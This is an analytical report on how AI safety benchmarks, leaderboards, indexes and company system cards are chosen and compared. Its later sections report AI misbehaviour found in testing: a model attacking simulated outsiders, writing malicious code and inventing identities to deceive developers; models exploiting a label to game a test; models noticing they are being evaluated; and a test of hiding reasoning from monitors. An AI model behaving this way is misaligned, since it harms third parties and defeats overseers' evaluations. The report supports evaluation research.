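Grok leads on the three tests combined, but without XSTest, GLM leads by a wider margin. XSTest includes questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and a model loses marks for refusing them. Someone worried only about misuse might reasonably leave the test out, while someone choosing a model for customers probably wouldn't.

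Changing the weights has the same effect more gradually. Let *w* be XSTest's share of the total weight, with the rest split equally between the other two. Grok's score is 0.77(1 − *w*) + 0.96*w*, and GLM's is 0.90(1 − *w*) + 0.46*w*. The two are equal when 0.13(1 − *w*) = 0.50*w*, or *w* ≈ 0.21, so Grok leads whenever XSTest counts for more than about 21%.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used a plain average of the five tests to avoid choosing weights, but this still weights them equally. The 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, all obviously dangerous requests, count as much as the 58,492 questions of BBQ.

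In an unweighted average, the tests on which models differ most have the most influence. CAIS averages six tests on its dashboard, where lower scores indicate safer models. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 34.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 42.3. Nearly all of that gap came from one test, which measures how often a model fails to refuse hazardous questions about viruses. Without it, the scores would have been 33.3 and 33.9.

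Leaderboard compilers must also decide how to handle missing and faulty results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on BBQ, although guessing among BBQ's three answers would earn about 0.33. Most likely, the scoring program couldn't read its answers or a filter blocked them. Gemini's listed average of 0.87 excludes BBQ, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. Mistral Large 3 also did worse than guessing on BBQ, scoring 0.14, but its average includes that result and ranks it last. If BBQ were excluded for every model, GLM 5.1 would be last instead.

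### What the suites contain

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues checked nine popular suites, or sets of tests that people run and report together. Six were general and three were devoted to safety. Together they used 26 of the 144 open safety datasets in the review, and 17 of those 26 appeared in only one suite. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the only dataset to appear in four suites. Five others, including BBQ and XSTest, appeared in three.

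By these counts, two suites shared less than one dataset on average (24 overlaps across 36 pairs). A model could therefore do well on one suite and badly on another without either result being wrong. The suites also had different gaps. TrustLLM, the broadest, had no test of sycophancy or of knowledge about chemical weapons, while another safety leaderboard left out social bias and unnecessary refusals.

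Four prominent leaderboards had even less in common by 2026. HELM Safety still used its original five tests in May. For AILuminate, released in December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons commissioned new prompts on 12 kinds of hazard instead of combining existing tests. It kept about half of the prompts hidden from developers and rates models on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes AILuminate's ratings.

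The data company Scale AI publishes a separate ranking for each test. In October 2026 the front page of Scale Labs showed 19 rankings, only two of which were about safety. Fortress measures whether models help with threats to national security and public safety, and DistressBench measures how well they support people in a crisis. Scale AI had earlier run safety rankings for the honesty test MASK and for PropensityBench.

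The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched its dashboard in late 2025. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS runs the models itself so that readers can compare them on the same tests.

| Leaderboard | Safety tests | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | BBQ, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam, XSTest | Various outside teams |
| AILuminate | One set of prompts on 12 hazards | MLCommons and its contractors |
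| Scale Labs | Fortress, DistressBench | Scale |
| CAIS dashboard | Agent Red Teaming, virology refusals, overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam, MASK, Machiavelli, TextQuests Harm | CAIS helped write several |

No safety test appears on more than one of the four, and TruthfulQA isn't on any of them. Scale also ranks models on Humanity's Last Exam, but that ranking measures how many hard questions they answer correctly, not how safe they are.

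HELM Safety provides unusually direct evidence that a catalogue can influence a leaderboard. Kaiyom and colleagues say they picked its five tests using their own survey and one by Röttger and colleagues. Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen, who both worked on the Röttger survey, were also lead authors on two of the tests, XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests respectively. However, Kaiyom and colleagues had a reason for including each test, and XSTest was already well known, so they might have picked the same tests without the Röttger survey.

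### Ranking models on one's own tests

Organisations that rank models often use tests they wrote themselves. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS co-wrote at least three of the six tests on its dashboard. Scale's teams wrote Fortress (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, *FORTRESS*, 2025). Stanford also ranks models on AIR-Bench, which tests compliance with regulations and company policies. Three of the researchers behind HELM Safety helped write it.

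There are good reasons for this, since a test's authors know how to run it and may have written it because nothing suitable existed. But nobody independent has judged the test to be better than the alternatives, and the leaderboard gives it publicity that other tests don't get.

The ranking organisation may also have ties to the companies it ranks. Meta, which bought 49% of Scale in 2025, had the top three models on DistressBench in October 2026. The result may be fair, but it would be more convincing if someone unconnected with Meta repeated it. MLCommons' members include companies whose models it rates.

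A developer doesn't necessarily benefit from being ranked on its own test. Anthropic created AnthropicRedTeam, a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, but four of the eight models with scores in May 2026 did better on it than its Claude Opus 4.7.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. Its staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence, and outside experts give the grades. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas.

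The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) includes four benchmark suites among its nine "Current Harms" indicators: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the CAIS dashboard. The institute gives a reason for choosing each suite, such as AIR-Bench's close connection to emerging regulation, but leaves the choice of individual tests to the people who run the suites. When CAIS added MASK to its dashboard, for instance, MASK also became part of the evidence for companies' grades.

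Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas. If an expert weighted all nine indicators in Current Harms equally, the four suites together would make up about 7% of the overall grade (4/9 × 1/6). BBQ, one of five tests in HELM Safety, would make up less than 0.5%.

Companies' own tests count separately under "Risk Assessment". There the experts consider whether a company looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and how openly it describes its methods. A company can therefore get credit for a test that isn't on any leaderboard.

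The table gives the July 2026 results alongside the benchmark scores that the experts saw.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is safer) | Current Harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | D− | D+ (1.32) |
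| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D− | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F | F (0.33) |

Mistral came last on all four suites, while Alibaba came first on HELM Safety, Z.ai on AIR-Bench and Anthropic on the other two.

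Benchmark scores evidently didn't determine the grades. xAI scored the same as Google DeepMind on three suites and better on the fourth, yet it got an F for Current Harms while Google DeepMind got a C. The experts criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, which none of the four suites would have revealed. The Future of Life Institute itself advises treating benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

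Some of the scores are also unreliable. Google DeepMind's 0.77 on AIR-Bench must be a mistake, because the same sheet lists its four category scores as 0.81 to 0.85, and an average can't be lower than all the scores in it. Alibaba's score on the CAIS dashboard leaves out Agent Red Teaming, for which it had no result. To stay ahead of Google DeepMind with that test included, Alibaba would have needed to score below 64.5 on it, and only Anthropic and OpenAI scored that low.

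Mistral's broader objection, as it told Axios, is that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because their customers add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about what the benchmarks measure, though many customers may not add any. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views probably affect the grades for companies' plans and policies more than the benchmark scores, which come from elsewhere.

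### Whether companies respond

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in July 2026 that its survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also said that more than half of the companies now answer the survey, after little or no interest at first, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. But Tegmark has a stake in the index, and the article doesn't mention any test that a company added or changed because of it. Answering the survey is also one of the index's 37 indicators, so companies have a reason to respond even if they plan to change nothing. xAI didn't respond in 2026, for the first time since the index began.

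Meta's reporting changed the most. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 evidence sheet shows that Meta had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons but disclosed no details of its methods. The sheet lists nothing from Meta on automated AI research or scheming. In 2026, Meta published a long report on Muse Spark that described its chemical, biological and cybersecurity tests and compared the model with others. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and moderate or lower with them.

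The index may have contributed to this change, but Meta had also replaced its AI leadership and started a new series of models. New laws were another reason to publish more. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model.

Seven companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, and their average score barely changed, rising from 1.40 to 1.47. Six of the seven improved, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Small differences mean little because the indicators and the panel changed between editions.

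Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, had a larger rise that didn't last. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the next edition. The rise looks like a response to public scoring, but Stanford had also begun asking developers to submit information directly. The criteria and the list of companies changed too, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

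### Unequal access to a ranking

There is much stronger evidence that companies work to improve their position on capability leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The study covered how well models please users, not how safe they are.

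Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises a company's ranking even if the versions are all equally good. If random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average.

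Large companies also received more of Arena's data. By the study's estimates, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got 30%. In an experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Private submissions are less of a problem on HELM Safety and the CAIS dashboard, because their maintainers run the models themselves. But a developer can download most of HELM Safety's prompts and practise on them as often as it likes before release. Scale tries to prevent this by keeping some datasets private and by ranking a model only if its developer has never seen the prompts.

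Arena also influences safety rankings indirectly. The Future of Life Institute used Arena's April 2026 standings to help decide which companies to grade, and Röttger and colleagues used Arena to choose which models' safety reports to examine.

### A small common set of tests

Some researchers want every developer to run the same few safety tests. Röttger and colleagues argue that this would make comparisons more meaningful and give companies a reason to build safer models. Without shared tests, researchers may be unable to tell which model is best, as has happened with models for satellite images.

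HELM Safety shows how a shared set of tests can reveal weaknesses in models. Kaiyom and colleagues ran its five tests on 24 models from nine developers and found that GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on BBQ and that one of Mistral's models did poorly even on SimpleSafetyTests. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo both complied with a request to write an email persuading strangers to send money. The developers might not have run these tests themselves, or might not have published the results.

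A common set of evaluations also saves money, because one organisation can run the tests and everyone else can use the scores. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had scores from four suites for eight companies without running any tests itself.

Public comparison could also put pressure on companies that lag behind, although the evidence from the safety indexes is weak. The Arena study suggests that companies will work hard for a good ranking when customers notice it, and that some of that work will go toward raising the score instead of improving the model.

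Training to the test is therefore a serious objection. Nobody has shown that a developer did this with HELM Safety, but the leaderboard has become less useful for comparing the best models, three of which scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in May 2026. Kaiyom and colleagues warned at its launch that the top scores were already close to the limit. The scores may reflect real improvement, special preparation or both, and readers can't tell which from the leaderboard.

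High scores on a fixed set of prompts can also hide weaknesses. Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench on nine models after adding program-generated text that helps break safeguards. Scores fell by an average of 26%, and the ranking changed: Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.91 to 0.63, below GPT-4o mini, which fell from 0.85 to 0.77. A developer that prepared only for the original prompts could easily have missed these weaknesses.

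The other main objection is that companies would neglect whatever the common set left out. This is plausible, but a common set can't have caused the present gaps, because the suites share so few tests. An index can also reward companies for testing broadly. The experts ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment in July 2026 partly because it tested for a wider range of dangers than its competitors.

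A small common set of tests seems worth having if its maintainers replace the questions regularly and developers still get credit for other tests. Keeping some prompts hidden, as MLCommons and Scale do, makes it harder to train to the test, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Readers can tell that something went wrong with Gemini on BBQ because the questions are public and HELM Safety gives a separate score for each test. If HELM Safety had published only the average of 0.87, outsiders would not have known that a test was missing.

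## What AI companies report when they release a model

Leaderboard maintainers give every model the same tests, but a company that releases a model decides which results to publish and where. Companies report different tests in release announcements than in system cards, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

### Launch announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks in announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, and by their account none dealt with safety problems such as social bias or prompt injection. The announcements for 27 of the models named no benchmarks.

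Baack and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, so their findings don't show that the companies skipped safety testing. An announcement can also discuss safety without naming a benchmark. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it reported that its own automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI published a separate public summary of safety results when it released GPT-6 Astra that September. Readers can't easily use either to compare the two companies' models, because each company mainly describes improvements on its own earlier ones.

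The count of zero also depends on what a benchmark is for. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was the second most popular benchmark in the study. Its makers wrote it to help researchers study a safety problem, how people can supervise AI when they can't easily check its answers, but companies report it as a measure of ability.

Most benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. A few were much more common. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, while the tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

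This is partly because companies like to report their own tests. For 36 of the benchmarks, a company had at least helped to write the test it used on its own model, and OpenAI alone had written ten. Rivals have little reason to publicise such tests. But these 36 account for at most a quarter of the benchmarks that only one company used. Most of the others probably reflect different products and different ideas about what customers want to know.

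Companies that use the same benchmark may describe it differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop companies from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted directly with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the year's announcements came after that report. The exam had come out in January, so about half of the period was still to come when the report appeared, and use of a new test normally grows. Companies kept using the exam, but they might have used it more without the criticism.

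They may also have had good reason to continue. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam. If 29% of those questions were wrong and the rest of the exam was sound, the errors would affect only about 5% of it.

### Safety results in 2024

The best early count of safety results comes from Röttger and colleagues, who read the technical reports, blog posts and model cards for the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena on 25 July 2024. The models came from 29 releases, and 16 of these had safety results. The other 13 had none, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which led the ranking.

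Of the 11 releases that relied at least partly on undisclosed data, three (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) reported results only on such data. Developers used only 14 open datasets across all 29 releases. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ in six, while six datasets appeared only once. Google's Gemma 2, an unusually thorough release, used seven of the 14 and noticeably raised the total.

Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of ability, which makes its lead less impressive. None of the five most reported datasets was newer than 2022, although more than two-thirds of the datasets in the review came out in 2023 or later. Developers may have kept the older tests to compare new models with old ones. They may also have taken the tests from earlier reports without looking much further.

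### The tests in a 2026 system card

System cards have since become far more detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dozens of evaluations, many of which test agents that run code and use other software. The table lists most of the named evaluations and the main groups of unnamed ones.

| Risk | Evaluation | Author | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | Production Benchmarks | OpenAI, from users' conversations | No |
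| Health advice | HealthBench, HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | Yes |
| Prompt injection | GPT-Red attacks | OpenAI | None described |
| Prompt injection | 1,810 attacks from IPI Arena | Gray Swan, a security company | None described |
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio | Published method; questions from SecureBio |
| Biology | ProtocolQA, open-ended | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | Multiple-choice original |
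| Biology | Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | No |
| Biology | TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | None described |
| Biology | Four tests of predicting laboratory results | OpenAI with companies and academics | No for three; none described for the other |
| Hacking | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench | Outside teams | Yes |
| Hacking | Sandbox Bench; ExploitBench with newer flaws | OpenAI | No |
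| Hacking | FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench, Atomic Challenges | Irregular, a security company | None described |
| AI research | PostTrainBench Lite | Outside team, shortened by OpenAI | Full original |
| AI research | MLE-Bench Revised | OpenAI | 2024 original |
| AI research | Research debugging, KernelGen 1P | OpenAI | No |
| Alignment | Tests of obeying restrictions and being honest | OpenAI | None described |
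| Alignment | Simulated supply-chain attacks; research sabotage | UK AISI | None described |
| Alignment | Six tests of deception and sabotage | Apollo Research | None described |

Outsiders can repeat the hacking tests most easily. For the alignment tests, they mostly have to trust OpenAI or the groups it invited. OpenAI wrote at least two of its alignment tests after it finished training the model, so it can't have trained the model on them.

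ExploitBench shows why a company might want private tests. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and a model gets credit for turning them into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. On one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI suspected that the model's knowledge of old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a private version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The private version probably measures the model's ability better, but no other company's score on it is available for comparison.

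Private tests can be faulty too. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told that only one did. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test's software that included the phrase "single_true", and it has now retired the test. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding the flaw if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

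The company also controls how much outside testers can see. Apollo Research had three days with the model, but could read its reasoning while running large numbers of tests on only two of those days. At the highest reasoning setting, the model said in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doubted that the low rates of bad behaviour it found were substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Without that warning, a reader might take Apollo's name in the card as an endorsement of the model.

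### Tests that recur and tests that last

Some tests appear in several companies' documents. Anthropic also reported ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Both companies used prompt-injection tests from Gray Swan, though they may not have used the same one. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on one of these tests. In biology, VCT and questions from ProtocolQA appear in both OpenAI's card and xAI's for Grok 4.20.

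Much of the overlap in hacking tests probably comes from a shared need for harder ones. The older tests had become too easy for the models, and few teams can build a realistic test of attacks on browsers or operating systems. Companies looking for a harder test in the same year are likely to find the same few candidates, even without a common adviser or curated list.

OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a SafeBench winner, in earlier assessments. By September 2026 the company had retired it, along with a private set of hacking challenges, because its models did too well on both. A large company may use a test of a fast-improving ability for only a year or two.

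Some biology tests have lasted longer. OpenAI used four for its o3 model in April 2025. Three of them, VCT, ProtocolQA, and Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, were still among the four it used to decide whether GPT-6 Astra could help novices create known biological threats. These tests come with results from human experts, which are expensive to replace. For example, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates take ProtocolQA, and SecureBio recruited 36 virologists for VCT.

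OpenAI is nonetheless considering retiring two of the current four tests. For its other biological threshold, which concerns helping experts develop new threats, it has already dropped two of three tests and added three others.

The Production Benchmarks have also remained in use. OpenAI used them for GPT-5.2, after its earlier tests of harmful conversations had become too easy. They consist of difficult conversations based on real use of OpenAI's products, so no other company could easily have made the same test.

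A test can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns that it changes policies, scoring programs and datasets over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. For example, it has changed how it scores ExploitBench since the GPT-5.6 Sol card, which slightly raised the results.

OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card within three weeks. On 22 September it corrected the HealthBench scores, which came from a misconfigured test, and added results from new versions of some alignment tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for later models, so someone who read only the original card would miss some results. Anyone who counts how often companies report a test needs to record which version of each card they read and when.

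### How companies choose biology tests

Outsiders have studied companies' choices most closely in biology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, covers the tests that eight companies had reported by June 2025. Anthropic described ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI four for o3, while Google DeepMind and Meta gave less information. Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, although xAI had named VCT in a draft policy in February 2025.

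Sets of automatically scored questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench (including ProtocolQA) and WMDP.

Ho and Berg consider VCT by far the most informative of the three, because it covers the practical know-how needed to produce an animal virus. LAB-Bench measures whether a model would be a useful assistant in ordinary biology research. In ProtocolQA, for instance, the model has to find a mistake added to a published procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its makers wanted it mainly for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

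At least one of the three most popular tests was therefore designed for a different purpose, and another may have been. Companies probably chose them largely because they existed, were cheap to run and allowed comparisons. These are reasonable considerations, but they don't guarantee that a test measures the risk in question. By mid-2025, leading models also scored close to the maximum on LAB-Bench and WMDP. A low score on such tests is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could help an amateur in a real laboratory.

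More realistic tests exist, but companies seldom describe them well enough for outsiders to judge. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without help from a model. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%, but Anthropic didn't explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores is very unlikely to.

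They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out a serious risk. They also pointed out that a company has an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result may delay a product.

OpenAI's newer tests are closer to research work. One uses unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying proteins from 35 mammals. The model gets some of the results and has to predict the rest. The answers could not have been found online, which solves one problem with older tests. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting the results of a finished experiment is still easier than designing a new virus.

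OpenAI also had to decide what score would be alarming. It set the thresholds for the three new tests partly through internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes these thresholds as preliminary. The model did not cross any of them. A company that chooses both the test and the threshold has a lot of control over the conclusion, even if it chooses both in good faith.

### One test, several scores

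Companies can also run the same biology test in different ways. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of 28 items that a report should include, such as the number of questions and the scores of human experts. Two of them usually judged each item separately before all three discussed the results.

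All three companies had used some form of VCT. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its score but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six biology and chemistry tests and roughly matched them on the others. The original report showed only that it had beaten earlier versions of Gemini.

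OpenAI used a version of VCT in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The choice of version affected whether o3 looked any better than its predecessor, o1.

| Model | Version of VCT | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | One correct answer | OpenAI | 59% |
| o3 | One correct answer | OpenAI | 59% |
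| o1 | All correct statements | SecureBio | 35% |
| o3 | All correct statements | SecureBio | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | All correct statements | OpenAI | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | All correct statements, leaving out refusals | SecureBio | 57.8% |

There had been no progress on OpenAI's version but a clear improvement on SecureBio's. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it at the time. OpenAI had adopted the recommended version by the time it tested GPT-6 Astra.

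Reported scores also differ in how they treat refusals. A model that declines to answer a dangerous question gets no marks, which can make it seem less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as right answers, which raises GPT-6 Astra's VCT score from 55.8% to 63.1%. About 7.3% of the answers must therefore have been refusals. If OpenAI had excluded refusals instead, as SecureBio does, the model's score would have been 55.8/92.7, or about 60%.

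Correcting for refusals can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting questions correctly (63%), well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. It refused another 16. Counting the refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, and excluding them raises it to 86% (38 of 44). Either correction puts the model above the threshold, but a reader who saw only the raw score would have had reason to think it was below.

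Reed and colleagues compared the three reports on 23 criteria and found that each of 16 was fully or partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, for instance, or explained what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

These were among the most detailed reports available, so other companies' reports were probably worse. But all three came out before STREAM, so no company had a chance to follow it. McCaslin was also the lead author of the paper that proposed STREAM, and other experts might put different items on the list.

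### Petri, from Anthropic to a rival's system card

Companies don't release most of the tests they write, but Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. The user describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the people and software that the tested model deals with, and another reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Setting up a situation this way takes much less time than programming a realistic environment.

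Within a year, other organisations had adapted Petri for their own testing. xAI based its auditing tool on Petri, and UK AISI used an internal version to test GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI's system card therefore included results from software that Anthropic had started. Petri runs on AISI's Inspect, which must have made it easier for AISI to adopt.

AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders while trying to solve a hard hacking exercise. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Other models simulated the effects of its actions, so it could not harm anyone. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, it attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 samples (12%). In some, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out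 internet access more explicitly, it attacked outsiders in 2 of 500 samples.

OpenAI had tested for something similar by placing tempting but forbidden targets in its own hacking exercises, and GPT-6 Astra attacked none of them. AISI's test therefore revealed a problem that OpenAI's had missed. But the model's reasoning often included the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated, and it sometimes identified mistakes in the environment. It may have attacked only because it treated the targets as fake. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

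Unlike a benchmark, Petri lets each organisation write its own situations and change how they are scored, so two Petri results may not be comparable. AISI took the idea for its test from recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, not from Anthropic. Petri probably made the test quicker to build, but AISI might have built its own simulator without it. Citation and download counts would barely reflect this kind of use, because AISI works with a private version and OpenAI names Petri only once in describing the test.

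### What the law leaves to companies

Governments have begun to require safety reports, but they leave the choice of tests largely to companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put these summaries in a system card. Each developer writes its own framework for the assessments and can leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

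The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that sign agree to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The code mentions types of evaluation, such as question sets and studies of how much a model helps people, but doesn't require any particular benchmark. Companies send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

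Both sets of rules therefore influence which subjects companies cover more than which tests they use. A company could probably comply with either set using only private tests. This flexibility helps because a law naming CVE-Bench in 2025 would already be out of date. It also means that two companies can meet their legal duties and still publish results that nobody can compare.

### Researchers follow the companies

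Companies' choices of which benchmarks to report influence which ones researchers study. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. They chose some of these from the results tables that five developers had published with recent models, taking only benchmarks that at least two of the developers had reported. They reasoned that a test that several companies had chosen independently must be important evidence of ability.

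They took the rest from papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, without considering popularity. The companies' tables covered abilities, so most or all of the 22 safety and alignment benchmarks in the audit presumably came from the conference. The agent reported a serious fault in 42% of the tasks in these benchmarks, the highest rate of any subject, compared with 26% overall and 13% in mathematics. About half of the problems in safety tests concerned scoring, such as unreliable AI judges. An audit limited to the tests in the companies' tables might have missed these problems.

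The figure of 42% is probably too high, because the agent makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked an earlier version of the agent against repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of computer tasks, had made independently. The agent found 14 of the 21 repaired faults, or 17 counting partial matches. Between 58% and 71% of its reports matched a repair, and some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

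The agent flagged serious faults in 222 of the 500 tasks it checked in BackdoorLLM, which shared first prize in SafeBench. Some may be false alarms, since the test contains deliberately corrupted data that an automatic checker could easily misread. But others may be real, because the SafeBench judges are unlikely to have checked thousands of individual tasks.

Popularity with companies does not guarantee quality either. The agent found serious faults in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (27%), but in only 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The 27% rate is far above the 5% that FutureHouse's findings would imply if the other subjects were sound. Even if a third of the agent's reports were wrong, 18% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions would still have serious faults.

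A company that uses a test may also repair it. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser software, couldn't always determine whether a model had found the right flaw. OpenAI wrote a better scoring program and reported the improvement to the maintainer.

Researchers also build new safety tests out of benchmarks that companies already report. CoT-Control measures whether a model can control the reasoning it writes down before answering. A model that can do this might be able to hide its intentions from people who monitor its reasoning. The test's 13,000 tasks combine questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and three other popular benchmarks with instructions such as reasoning only in lower-case letters. Wrong answers in the original benchmarks matter little because CoT-Control scores whether the model followed the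 instruction. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 61% of the time when it wrote about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other researchers, including Akhtar and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, have used company reports to choose which tests to study. This is a sensible way to find tests that matter in practice, but it excludes any safety test that no developer has reported, however good it is.

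## Which risks get measured and which do not

A risk can go unmeasured because nobody has written a test for it, or because tests exist and nobody uses them. Curated lists and endorsements can directly help only in the second case.

### What the existing tests look for

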